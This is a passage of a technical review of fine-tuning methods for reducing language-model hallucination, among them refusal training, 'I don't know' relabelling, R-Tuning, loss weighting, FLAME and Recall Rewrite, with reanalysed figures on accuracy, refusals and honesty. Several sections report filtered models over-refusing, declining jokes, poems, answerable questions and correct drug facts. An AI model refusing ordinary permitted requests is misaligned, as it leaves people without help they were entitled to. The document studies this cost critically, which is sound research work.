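Refusal training appears to reduce hallucination the most, while making the model much less helpful. However, Wan and colleagues left refusals out of the hallucination rates, and the refusal-trained model declined 36.2% of the questions, so its rate covers only the questions it answered. A model can lower this rate by declining questions it would have got wrong, without answering any others better.

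The published percentages fit a total of 94 graded questions, which makes it possible to recover approximate counts:

| Treatment | Hallucinated answers | Clean answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 34 | 0 |
| Deletion | 51 | 43 | 0 |
| Refusal | 30 | 30 | 34 |

If the untreated model hallucinated on about nine in ten of the 34 questions that the other model refused, then the two models hallucinated equally often on the remaining 60, and leaving questions out would explain the whole improvement from 63.8% to 49.2%. If the refused questions were no harder than the rest, the improvement would be real. The truth is probably in between, because the researchers found that standard models hallucinated considerably more on the instructions that refusal-trained models declined.

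That finding also favours refusal training, since it means the model declined the right kind of question. Across the 94 questions, the refusal-trained model gave half as many hallucinated answers as the untreated model and only about four fewer clean ones. It gave about 21 fewer hallucinated answers and 13 fewer clean ones than the model trained with deletion. Whether refusal training or deletion is better depends on how much harm a false answer does.

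Hallucination rates can be misleading when a model refuses most questions. After refusal training, Pythia 7B's hallucination rate on TruthfulQA fell from 85.1% to 60.0%, but the model declined 94.7% of the questions, and the second rate is based on three hallucinations in five answers. Helpfulness dropped from 4.49 to 1.13. The audit had flagged only about 30% of Pythia's training examples, so the model refused far more often than refusals appeared in its training data.

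Deletion reduced hallucination most consistently, lowering the rate in all 16 combinations of four models and four tests. Helpfulness never fell by more than 0.07 points. The average reduction in hallucination was only 2.9 points, though. The largest was 9.6 points, for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, while the rate for Llama 2 13B on the same questions fell by half a point. The comparison also lacks a control in which the same number of examples were deleted at random. Si and colleagues used a more drastic form of deletion, selecting demonstrations by familiarity and quality and discarding at least 85% of the dataset.

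Adding the reference text should in theory work well because it puts the demonstrator's knowledge in the prompt, but users don't attach a reference text to their questions. Adding the text lowered hallucination for the two Llama models and Mistral on every test, but raised it for Pythia on three of the four. The researchers suspect that Pythia had seen so many prompts with a text attached that it struggled without one.

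The evidence is mixed on whether open-book tuning helps when the prompt contains a source, which is where it might be expected to help most. On two tests of summarising from supplied text, Pythia's answers overlapped more with the reference answers after the tuning. Llama 2 7B's overlap fell from 27.1 to 24.6 on one test and barely changed on the other.

### The price of "I don't know"

The drawback of relabelling is easier to measure with short questions, because every answer is right, wrong or missing. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues changed every unknown answer to "I don't know" in the training set that was half known and half unknown. With early stopping, accuracy on the questions that the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model now answered only 58.7% of the test questions.

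Multiplying the two figures shows that the relabelled model got 0.618 × 0.587, or 36.3%, of all questions right. The same calculation for each model gives these shares of all test questions:

| Unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
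| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling didn't add to the model's knowledge. With early stopping, correct answers fell by 6.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 34.6, or about five fewer errors for each correct answer lost. If a correct answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero, relabelling raises the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of a point. That would be true of most medical or legal questions, but perhaps not of casual trivia.

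Relabelling also reduced the harm from long training. Between early stopping and epoch 50, the share of correct answers fell by 4.2 points with the original labels and by 1.9 points with the new ones. This fits either explanation of the harm, because the model no longer has new facts to store and no longer practises stating things it doesn't know.

Deleting the unknown examples would not have reduced wrong answers in the same way. In the same experiments, removing them left accuracy at early stopping almost unchanged, so a model trained on only the known half would still have answered more than half the questions wrongly. It would also have had no examples of abstaining on unfamiliar questions, and such examples taught Kang and colleagues' models to abstain.

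### R-Tuning and the single-answer audit

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *R-Tuning*. To audit the data, they ask the base model each training question once. They put the question in a "certain" set if the answer matches the reference and in an "uncertain" set if it doesn't.

The standard version of R-Tuning keeps every reference answer and adds a question about whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant replaces each uncertain answer with one of 16 phrases such as "The answer is unknown". Zhang and colleagues prefer the standard version because replacement discards correct answers that the model could learn from.

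Later work revealed a drawback to that preference. A model trained on "She died in 1874. I am unsure" learns to label its guesses, which deals with the bluffing. But it still has to store the new date, and storing new facts seems to disturb old ones. Zhang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which may have been too short for much of this damage to appear.

With the replacement variant, LLaMA 7B answered 44.1% of the familiar-domain questions in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and got 86.0% of those answers right. It therefore answered 37.9% of these questions correctly and 6.2% incorrectly, compared with 63.7% and 36.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The variant lost 25.8 percentage points of right answers to avoid 30.1 points of wrong ones, a much worse trade-off than in the PaLM 2-S experiment. It is a net gain only if a wrong answer does nearly as much harm as a right one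 does good, or more.

The likely reason is that the audit was crude. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 7B got only 37.8% of these test questions right, so an audit of similar training questions would flag more than 60% of them as unknown. Yet ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 63.7%. Some of that gain may come from learned guessing, such as naming the most common occupation, but a good part probably comes from facts that the untuned model knew but failed to give in one attempt. Relabelling taught the model to withhold those facts. By contrast, Gekhman and colleagues called a question unknown only after 170 wrong answers.

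After the same treatment, LLaMA 7B answered 9.6% of the multiple-choice questions from familiar subjects in MMLU, and got fewer than half of those right. LLaMA 13B answered 42.5%. Before training, the 7B model had got 26.8% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the audit must have marked most of its training questions as uncertain.

R-Tuning generalised to questions that nobody can answer. One test consists of questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo. LLaMA 7B declined 99.2% of these after standard R-Tuning and 20.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Declining such questions is useful, but a model that also declined most ordinary exam questions would score well on this test even if it couldn't distinguish them from unanswerable ones.

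### Giving doubtful examples less weight

Deletion and relabelling both need a cut-off, so an example just above it gets different treatment from one just below. Weighting partly avoids this by making each example count in proportion to how well the model knows it. Like self-distillation, it changes the training loss, but it still needs an audit to set the weights.

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *KaFT*, applied this to medical exam questions. They put each question's options in ten different orders and sampled ten answers for each order, so the score is the share of right answers out of 100. They then ranked the 10,178 training questions by score, split them into four equal groups, and minimised

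L = −(1/N) Σ_i R_i log P(a_i | q_i)

Here q_i is the question with its options, a_i is the right answer, and R_i is the weight, which is 0.1 for the lowest-scoring group, 0.5 for the next, and 1 for the two highest. An example with a weight of 0.1 has a tenth as much influence on the update to the model's parameters as it would with full weight.

Training on the lowest group alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Llama 3 8B averaged 54.4% on six medical tests after training on a random quarter of the data, but 27.2% after training on the lowest quarter. The model trained on the lowest quarter scored 25.1% on the test questions it should have found easiest, about what random guessing among four options would give. Models trained on any of the other groups got at least 98% of those questions right.

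Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain all of this. A model that knows nothing about a question should get it right about a quarter of the time by guessing. On the hardest test questions, the models trained on the three better-known groups got only 6% to 13% right, so they must usually have preferred a particular wrong answer. Training on such questions teaches the model to reject answers that look right to it. The lowest group therefore seems to consist mostly of questions on which the model has a firm false belief, and questions it knows nothing about may have ended up in the group above.

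Zhong and colleagues compared weighting with two alternatives, deleting the lowest group and replacing that group's answers with the model's own. The first four rows of this table give average accuracy on the six medical tests. For the last three rows, they trained Llama 3 8B on one other subject and averaged its accuracy on tests in all three subjects.

| Model and training data | Equal weights | Lowest group deleted | Model's own answers | Weighted |
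|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, medicine | 46.6 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, medicine | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine | 54.6 | 55.3 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3 3B, medicine | 47.2 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, history | 65.9 | 64.0 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, engineering | 59.9 | 59.3 | 57.2 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, law | 63.2 | 61.9 | 60.0 | 64.3 |

Weighting scored highest in every row, beating equal weights by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Deletion helped in three rows and hurt in four. The researchers chose the weights by trying several values on the medical tests, which may have inflated the gains there. The gains in the other three subjects are about as large, so tuning probably doesn't account for them. The gains are small, however, and accuracy on an exam where the model must always choose an option doesn't measure whether it has become less likely to answer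 when it doesn't know.

Zhong and colleagues also report that Llama 3 8B scored higher on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, with weighting (57.4%) than without it (55.4%). But HaluEval measures how well a model spots hallucinations in texts it is given, which is a different skill from avoiding them in its own answers.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) combines weighting with relabelling, and applies both to written answers. The audit samples five answers per question, each after a different set of solved examples, and another model judges whether they are right. If *s* is the share of right answers, the weight is

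w = (5s + 1) / 6

An example that the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and an example it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. In the second case, the training text keeps the answer, as in standard R-Tuning, and adds a special token for "I don't know" at the end.

The weights alone improved accuracy slightly. Averaged over three question sets, Llama 3.2 3B got 38.0% right with ordinary fine-tuning, 39.2% with weights, and 36.9% when trained only on questions it seemed able to answer. Adding the uncertainty token to the weighted training lowered accuracy to 37.0%.

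The paper's main claim is that the token appears in the right places more often than it does after R-Tuning. It reports how often the models marked a right answer as uncertain, and how often a marked answer was wrong. Together with accuracy, these figures also determine what share of the wrong answers each model caught:

| Question set | Method | Right answers marked uncertain | Wrong answers marked uncertain |
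|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
| HaluEval | Weighted | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
| MedQA (medicine) | Weighted | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| SciQ (science) | Weighted | 4% | 22% |

The weighted model raised far fewer false alarms but left many more errors unmarked. On the medical questions, it was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since R-Tuning marked nearly everything. On the science questions, the weighted model caught only about one error in five. Users might prefer R-Tuning if they want a warning before every likely error, or the weighted model if they would soon learn to ignore constant warnings.

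The same experiments show that errors in an audit can carry over into the trained model. When the researchers judged the sampled answers by exact matching, 40.0% of the science questions appeared completely unknown to the model, compared with 14.4% when another language model judged the answers. Exact matching must have produced many false unknowns, and the model learned from them. After training, it marked 19.0% of its right answers as uncertain, compared with 3.7% when the audit used the language model judge.

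### Answers that the base model writes itself

A developer can also keep the question and let the base model write the answer. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this first on biographies with Llama 2 7B. The base model wrote one set of training biographies alone and another with retrieved documents. The set written with documents was much more accurate, with a FactScore of 55.4 against 39.1. But the model trained on that set was less accurate than the one trained on the unaided biographies, scoring 35.7 against 37.9.

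DPO did much more damage. Lin and colleagues used the biographies written with documents as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers. The model's FactScore fell to 23.5, and its false claims per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9. This fits the imitation argument, because the training rewarded the model for sounding as if it had read documents it couldn't see.

For general instruction tuning, FLAME sorts instructions by type and doesn't test individual examples. A model classifies each instruction by whether it calls for a factual answer. If it does, ten answers sampled from the base model replace the human one. The prompt for the base model includes five similar instructions with their human answers as examples. Instructions that don't call for a factual answer, such as "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon", keep their human answers.

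Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions treated this way. The preference column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of the model trained only on human answers.

| Source of the training answers | Preferred | FactScore, biographies | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 50.0% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Base model only | 48.1% | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
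| Base model for factual instructions, human for the rest | 51.2% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The model trained on the mixed set made 1.2 fewer supported claims per biography and 7.3 fewer unsupported ones. The benefit was less clear on other prompts. FactScore rose from 38.6 to 41.4 on the factual questions in AlpacaEval, but stayed at about 54 on a third set of prompts because the model made fewer supported claims there as well as fewer unsupported ones.

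Sorting the instructions by type seems to matter. When the researchers skipped this step and trained on a mix of human and model answers for every instruction, the preference rate fell to 47.6% and the FactScore to 48.4.

FLAME trains the model on the base model's own answers, which contain errors, and this may reinforce those errors. Newman and colleagues got better results from generated text when they also filtered it. FLAME also replaces many good human answers that contain nothing unfamiliar to the model. An audit could keep more of the human writing by replacing only the examples it flags.

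In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on history, engineering and law, replacing flagged answers lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 4.8 points. The difference from biographies is probably due to the format. A model writing a biography can leave out a date it doesn't know and write something true instead, but in a multiple-choice exam it has to pick an option, and its own answer to a flagged question is nearly always wrong. Replacement therefore looks much safer for long answers than for short ones.

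### What developers have published

Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta drew on this research when instruction-tuning Llama 3, released in 2024, to keep the examples in line with what the model had learned in pre-training.

Meta's developers used a method they called a knowledge probe. They had Llama 3 write factual questions about passages from the pre-training data, then answer each question several times without the passage. Llama 3 also rated how correct and informative the answers were, using the passage as a reference. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the training answer.

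The probe tests knowledge question by question, but it creates new demonstrations rather than checking existing ones. It also tests only facts that appeared in the pre-training data. When Llama 3 fails on one of these, it may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common in large models. The refusal then teaches the model to decline to answer when it can't produce the fact, whether or not the fact is stored in its parameters. The distinction hardly matters to a user who would otherwise get a confident wrong answer.

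Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less specific approach. The developers filtered out training examples that contained certain personal information, unsafe or toxic output, mistaken statements about the model's identity, or duplicates. They also included data that encourages the model to hedge, to refuse, and to attribute statements to material in the prompt. The report states that this improved factuality scores without lowering others, but gives no figures.

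The report doesn't describe an example-by-example audit of what Gemma 4 knew, or explain how the developers chose which questions the model should refuse. If they chose them without testing the model, some refusals will have covered facts that Gemma 4 knew, and the same data would suit some of its five sizes, which range from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, better than others. But the passage on data filtering is only a few sentences long, and Google DeepMind may have run tests that it doesn't mention.

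## Whether filtering makes a model more honest, and what it costs

Filtering a dataset to match the model's own knowledge usually raises the percentage of true claims in the model's answers. That doesn't by itself make the model more honest. It may write less, keep to safer facts or refuse more questions without getting better at recognizing when it is wrong. It may also leave out true claims.

### Niche facts, truthfulness and helpfulness

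Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how filtering affects truthfulness and helpfulness. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on LFRQA, a set of 14,016 questions with human-written answers full of niche facts, and varied how much of the set they used. Each model wrote 500 biographies and 500 descriptions from WildHalu, a test about real-world entities, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page. Truthfulness is the percentage of atomic claims that a fact-checking model judged true. For helpfulness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA, and the score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties.

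| Share of LFRQA used | Truthfulness, biographies | Truthfulness, WildHalu | Helpfulness, biographies | Helpfulness, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.5 | 82.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| 40% | 53.4 | 79.0 | 15.6 | 21.9 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 75.3 | 16.8 | 22.6 |
| 100% | 50.2 | 73.8 | 15.6 | 22.0 |

More niche data made the models less truthful, even though Gekhman and colleagues had found that unknown examples did almost no harm with early stopping. Longer training could have been the cause, since ten times the data took about 1,300 updates instead of 130. But truthfulness rose with more data when the models were trained on a filtered version of LFRQA, without the quarter of claims that Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) marked as most doubtful, which suggests that longer training wasn't the cause.

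Helpfulness also fell as the niche data increased, so these four runs show no trade-off. LFRQA answers are short, averaging about nine claims compared with 44 in LIMA, and may have taught the models to be brief. The evidence for a trade-off comes from two other comparisons, in which removing the doubtful claims raised truthfulness but lowered helpfulness, and adding LIMA to the training data lowered truthfulness but raised helpfulness.

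Wu and colleagues checked these changes with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. Removing doubtful claims gave a p-value of 0.000015 for both helpfulness and truthfulness. Adding LIMA gave the same value for helpfulness and 0.00011 for truthfulness. The lower value is 1/2^16, the smallest that a one-sided test on 16 pairs can give, so the test seems to have compared 16 pairs of average scores, all of which moved in the same direction after the removal. However, the pairs aren't independent, because every model started from the same base and many shared training data.

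Besides differing in familiarity, the filtered answers contained fewer claims than the originals, and GPT-4o had rewritten them from a list, whereas people wrote the originals. A useful control would have had GPT-4o rewrite the answers after deleting a random quarter of the claims, but Wu and colleagues didn't include one.

A larger problem with the helpfulness score is that GPT-4o was instructed to reward depth and detail and to ignore correctness, so a model loses points for leaving out invented details just as it does for leaving out true ones. Counting claims gives a better idea of what a reader loses. Becker and colleagues applied the same CCP filter to OASST1, a set of crowd-written conversations, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the result. Across 500 biographies, true claims fell from 5,061 to 5,043, while false ones fell from about 9,000 to 6,100. On WildHalu, true claims rose slightly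 and false ones fell by about a quarter. For this model and dataset, filtering removed almost no correct information from the answers.

Wu and colleagues also cite a result that seems to contradict theirs. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, found that instruction tuning didn't lower Llama 2 7B's average score on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and that training on LIMA raised it from 53.1% to 55.9%. But when Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on LIMA alone, only 44.4% of its biographical claims were true, one of their lowest results.

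Both findings can be true. A model that picks from a list of options can't add false details, while a model that has learned to write 44 claims per answer may run out of facts it knows. Wu and colleagues report the percentage of true claims but not their number, so we can't tell from the comparison whether LIMA made the model worse at recalling facts or just led it to attempt more of them.

### Listing the doubtful claims

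Wu and colleagues' own solution, UNIT (uncertainty-aware instruction tuning), keeps each training answer as written and appends a note listing the claims that CCP marks as doubtful. If CCP marks more than ten claims, the list is replaced by a statement that the model is unsure about most of the answer. If it marks none, the note states that the model is confident. This is meant to train the model to write detailed answers and warn readers about the weak parts.

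The models learned to predict their own doubt scores fairly well, but their notes were poor at identifying false claims. The measure was balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (false claims listed / all false claims + true claims not listed / all true claims)

The paper's appendix swaps true and false in this formula, but the main text describes it correctly. The notes scored up to 72% against the doubt scores and between 50.5% and 54.7% against the facts.

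Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, half of them false, and the note lists four of the false claims and three of the true ones. Its balanced accuracy is 55%, slightly higher than that of any of these models. A reader who crossed out every listed claim would remove three true claims and still believe six false ones.

Better training on the same scores couldn't help much, because even the best cut-off on CCP reached only about 62%. The notes are honest only in the limited sense that they report the model's doubts. The model was confident when it made many of its errors, and many of the things it doubted were correct.

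Adding the notes made no statistically significant difference to the truthfulness or helpfulness of the answers themselves, but individual results varied widely. With LIMA alone, truthfulness on WildHalu fell from 77.4% to 67.6%. UNIT also leaves every unknown fact in the training data, so it doesn't address the forgetting that new facts cause.

### Fewer errors without more honesty

To find out whether a model has become more honest, we need to follow the same questions from before training to after it. The prudence and over-conservativeness scores of Yang and colleagues do this. Let n_WA be the number of questions that the model got wrong (W) before training and abstained on (A) afterwards, and so on, with R for right:

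prudence = (n_WA + n_AA) / (n_WW + n_WA + n_AW + n_AA)

over-conservativeness = n_RA / (n_RR + n_RW + n_RA)

Honesty is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Here are three invented outcomes of further training:

| Effect of training | The 600 right answers become (right / wrong / abstained) | The 400 wrong answers become (right / wrong / abstained) | Errors | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty |
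|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better recall | 590 / 10 / 0 | 90 / 310 / 0 | 320 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Random refusals | 420 / 0 / 180 | 0 / 280 / 120 | 280 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Well-aimed refusals | 540 / 0 / 60 | 0 / 160 / 240 | 160 | 60% | 10% | 75% |

All three models make fewer errors than before, but only the last is more honest. The model with better recall still answers confidently whenever it lacks the information. The model that refuses at random makes even fewer errors, but its refusals are unrelated to whether its answers would be wrong.

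The honesty score is also unaffected by the ten answers in the first row that went from right to wrong, so a model could forget a great deal and keep the same score. Yang and colleagues therefore report accuracy as well.

Training Llama 2 Chat 13B on the reference answers to 8,000 trivia questions left honesty at 50% and lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 71.5%. Training it instead on "I don't know" wherever the model's ten sampled answers were all wrong, and on its own correct answers elsewhere, raised honesty to 68.9%, with accuracy at 71.3%.

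Another version turned each of the ten sampled answers into a separate training example, replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". This gave the highest honesty, 75.9%, with over-conservativeness at 15.9%. On a different set of questions, over-conservativeness rose to 24.4%. The model had learned something general about what it didn't know, but it withheld more correct answers on unfamiliar kinds of question.

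### How much of the gain comes from refusals

Deleting unknown claims doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance. After training on the CCP-filtered data, Becker and colleagues' model refused only three of the 500 biographies. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, removes claims the base model can't recall under repeated questioning. If too little remains to answer the prompt, it replaces the whole answer with a refusal, as it did in 302 of 3,467 training examples.

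With this method, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. The model also refused 252 of the 500 requests, compared with four after ordinary training. Becker and colleagues report average claim counts for the people both models wrote about, which makes it possible to separate the effect of refusals from the effect of shorter answers:

| Biographies | True claims | False claims |
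|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Removed by 248 extra refusals | about 1,400 | about 5,100 |
| Removed by changes in the other 248 answers | about 1,100 | about 1,900 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

The refusals removed between three and four false claims for every true one, while the changes in the other answers removed fewer than two false claims for every true one. On the people both models wrote about, 49% of the ordinary model's claims were true. About 12 of the 20 points of improvement therefore came from declining the hardest requests, and only about 8 from better answers to the rest. FactScore, which rose from 34.1 to 76.4, exaggerates the improvement further in this study because it counts a refusal as fully correct.

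Most of these refusals were appropriate. For 224 of the 248 people, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show, and 21 of its 22 claims about her were false.

Results on UnknownBench are less encouraging. This test mixes answerable questions with an equal number that nobody can answer, because they rest on false premises or invented things. Becker and colleagues report what share of the unanswerable questions each model refused, and what share of its refusals were correct. Together, those two figures also determine how many answerable questions it refused:

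| Kind of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused, ordinary training | Unanswerable questions refused, Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused, ordinary training | Answerable questions refused, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real question with an invented noun | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

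Recall Rewrite made the model much more cautious but only slightly better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The share of questions it handled correctly fell by 1.8 points on the first test and rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points on the other two. Some refusals of answerable questions may still be honest, since a model with 4 billion parameters won't have learned every answer.

The best evidence that filtering matters comes from an experiment by Becker and colleagues. They kept the prompts and the 302 refusals the same and changed only the share of known claims in the other 1,777 training answers.

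| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused (of 500) | True claims | Share of claims true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same refusals, but only the one whose other training answers avoided claims it didn't know learned to refuse often. The imitation argument predicts this result, because mixing refusals with confident answers about facts the model doesn't know gives it contradictory examples to imitate.

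The experiment also suggests that a partial clean-up might help little, since raising the share of known claims from zero to half barely changed the share of true claims. However, it didn't test any share between 50% and 100%. About 79% of the claims in the original dataset were already known, and a dataset from a real audit that missed some unknown claims would also fall in that untested range.

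### Two kinds of lost information

Filtering deletes facts from the training data, and it can also lead a model to stop stating facts it still has.

The first loss is usually small. Recall Rewrite removed about 13% of the claims in the dataset, and the median rewritten answer kept 97% of its original length. A few thousand demonstrations are also an inefficient way to teach facts. Becker and colleagues recommend supplying missing knowledge through retrieved documents or further pre-training. A developer who wants the model to learn new facts from the demonstrations could use the self-distillation method from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, which taught a model most of them with little forgetting.

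Withheld knowledge is harder to notice. After ordinary training, Qwen3-4B-Base made 21 claims about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, all of them correct. After Recall Rewrite, it refused to answer. Both versions started from the same base model, so the second probably still had most of those facts. The Recall Rewrite version refused 55 questions on WildHalu, eight of them about subjects on which at least 70% of the ordinarily trained version's claims were true.

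A developer could check whether the filtered model still knows the facts that disappeared from its answers by asking it short, direct questions about them. If it answers correctly, it still has the knowledge, and a different prompt or a little more training may get it to state those facts again. If it fails, training may have damaged its knowledge, or the ordinary model may have been guessing. Becker and colleagues didn't run this check.

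The filtered model also refused requests that need few facts or none. On a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and opinions. These refusals explain its entire drop in score on that test. Some of its training examples had taught it to do this. For example, the rewriting model had replaced the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" with a refusal. Examples with code were also more likely to become refusals. Code appeared in 31% of the examples that became refusals, but in only 14% of the others. In seven cases, the rewriting model refused although the audit had removed no claims. A rule against refusing in such cases would be an easy fix.

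People who ask about obscure subjects probably bear most of the loss. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall rare facts even when they have stored them, so an audit that tests direct recall would wrongly class rare facts as unknown more often than popular ones. Letting the model reason first would reduce this imbalance, since reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

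The same people also gain the most, since they would otherwise receive the most false claims. Someone asking about Maja Jager loses nothing when the model refuses, but a patient asking about Lovenox loses correct and useful information. The balance could also differ a good deal between languages. Aijaz and colleagues took facts from Arabic Wikipedia and found that the models they tested didn't know most of them, so a strict filter would probably remove most of the factual content from an Arabic dataset. Becker and colleagues sorted refusals by how accurate the ordinary model had been, but not by topic or popularity, so we don't know which fields lose the most.

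### A fair test

A fair test of filtering would train several copies of the same base model: one on the full dataset, one on the filtered dataset, and one on a dataset with randomly chosen claims deleted. The third dataset should match the filtered one in number of examples, length of answers and mix of topics. The same model should rewrite the answers in every version, so that differences in style aren't mistaken for effects of filtering. Any refusals should appear on the same prompts in every version, and every copy should train for the same number of updates. Repeating each run a few times would show how much the results vary by chance. Adding a copy trained on the full data with self-distillation would also be useful, since a developer could choose that method instead of an audit.

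For short questions, researchers should record which answers were right, wrong or missing before and after training, as Yang and colleagues do. For long answers, they should count the true and false claims per request, treating a refusal as zero of each. A verifier that wasn't used in the filtering should check the answers.

They should also measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence scores let the researchers compare models more fairly when one refuses more often than the other. They can compare accuracy on, say, the half of the questions about which each model is most confident, where refusing more often gives no advantage.

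Published studies include some of these controls:

| Study | Comparison matched for amount of data | Answer length matched | Abstentions reported | Correct answers or claims counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Yes, and for topic | Short answers only | In the relabelling test | Yes |
| Newman and colleagues | Yes, with random deletion, for generated text | Yes, by number of claims | Yes | Yes |
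| Si and colleagues | Only with other filters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Becker and colleagues, share of known claims | Yes, with the same prompts | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the five compares calibration before and after filtering. Becker and colleagues didn't control for length, but this probably doesn't undermine their result. Their fully known training answers were the longest, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 12.6 in the fully unknown set. Longer answers usually give a model more chances to go wrong, yet training on this set produced the highest share of true claims.

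### Later training and larger models

Supervised fine-tuning is rarely the last stage of training, and later stages could make filtering unnecessary or undo it. Becker and colleagues compared their OLMo 3 7B models with the official versions that OLMo's developers released after each stage. The official stages were SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. These are the results on 500 biographies, with false claims calculated from the published percentages:

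| Model | Refusals | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 |
| Official, after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 |
| Ordinary SFT on OASST1 | 3 | 5,347 | about 9,000 |
| Recall Rewrite on OASST1 | 120 | 3,730 | about 4,200 |

The later official training stages removed more than half of the false claims without reducing the number of true ones, while Recall Rewrite lost 30% of the true claims. On WildHalu, 82.7% of the filtered model's claims were true, compared with 78.5% for the final official model, but the filtered model made about 500 fewer true claims. The official models trained on different and much larger datasets, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Becker and colleagues didn't apply reinforcement learning to a filtered model, so it's unclear whether combining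 the two would also combine their gains.

Reinforcement learning for factuality doesn't help every model. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tested it on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using a score that combines the share of claims that are correct with their number:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), where R = min(S / K, 1)

P is the share of claims that are correct, S is the number of correct claims, and K is the number expected from a good answer. An answer scores poorly if many of its claims are false or if it says very little. If K is 20, a cautious answer with 9 of 10 claims correct scores 0.60, and a fuller one with 18 of 30 correct scores 0.72.

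With two kinds of factuality reward, the average score changed by less than one point for Qwen3 4B and 8B. It rose by 1 to 2 points for Qwen3 14B and by more than 6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Training the models to abstain lowered the scores sharply, from 65.6 to 30.2 for Qwen3 8B.

Luo and colleagues got better results, raising the score by 3 to 10 points, by training models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer based mainly on the reliable steps. This resembles claim-by-claim filtering, except that the model learns to filter its own reasoning each time it answers. The labels came from checking claims against search results, so they measured whether the claims were true, not whether the model knew them.

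There is less evidence on larger models. Si and colleagues' filter raised the FactScore of Llama 3 70B by about 7 points, but that experiment also lacked a random-deletion control. The underlying problem persists despite larger models and newer training methods. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scores 14 models for honesty about their knowledge on 3,000 questions, with results from 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Models did worst on real but obscure facts, with an average score of 0.40. Models with similar total scores could differ in how often they answered and how confident they were, so a single score could hide a filter's effect.

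Later preference training can also make answers longer again. In *FactAlign* (2024), training a 2-billion-parameter model for factuality raised the number of factual claims from 66.8 to 135.1 but improved their accuracy only slightly. A developer who filters the demonstrations to stop a model from making claims beyond its knowledge should therefore repeat the comparison on the finished model.
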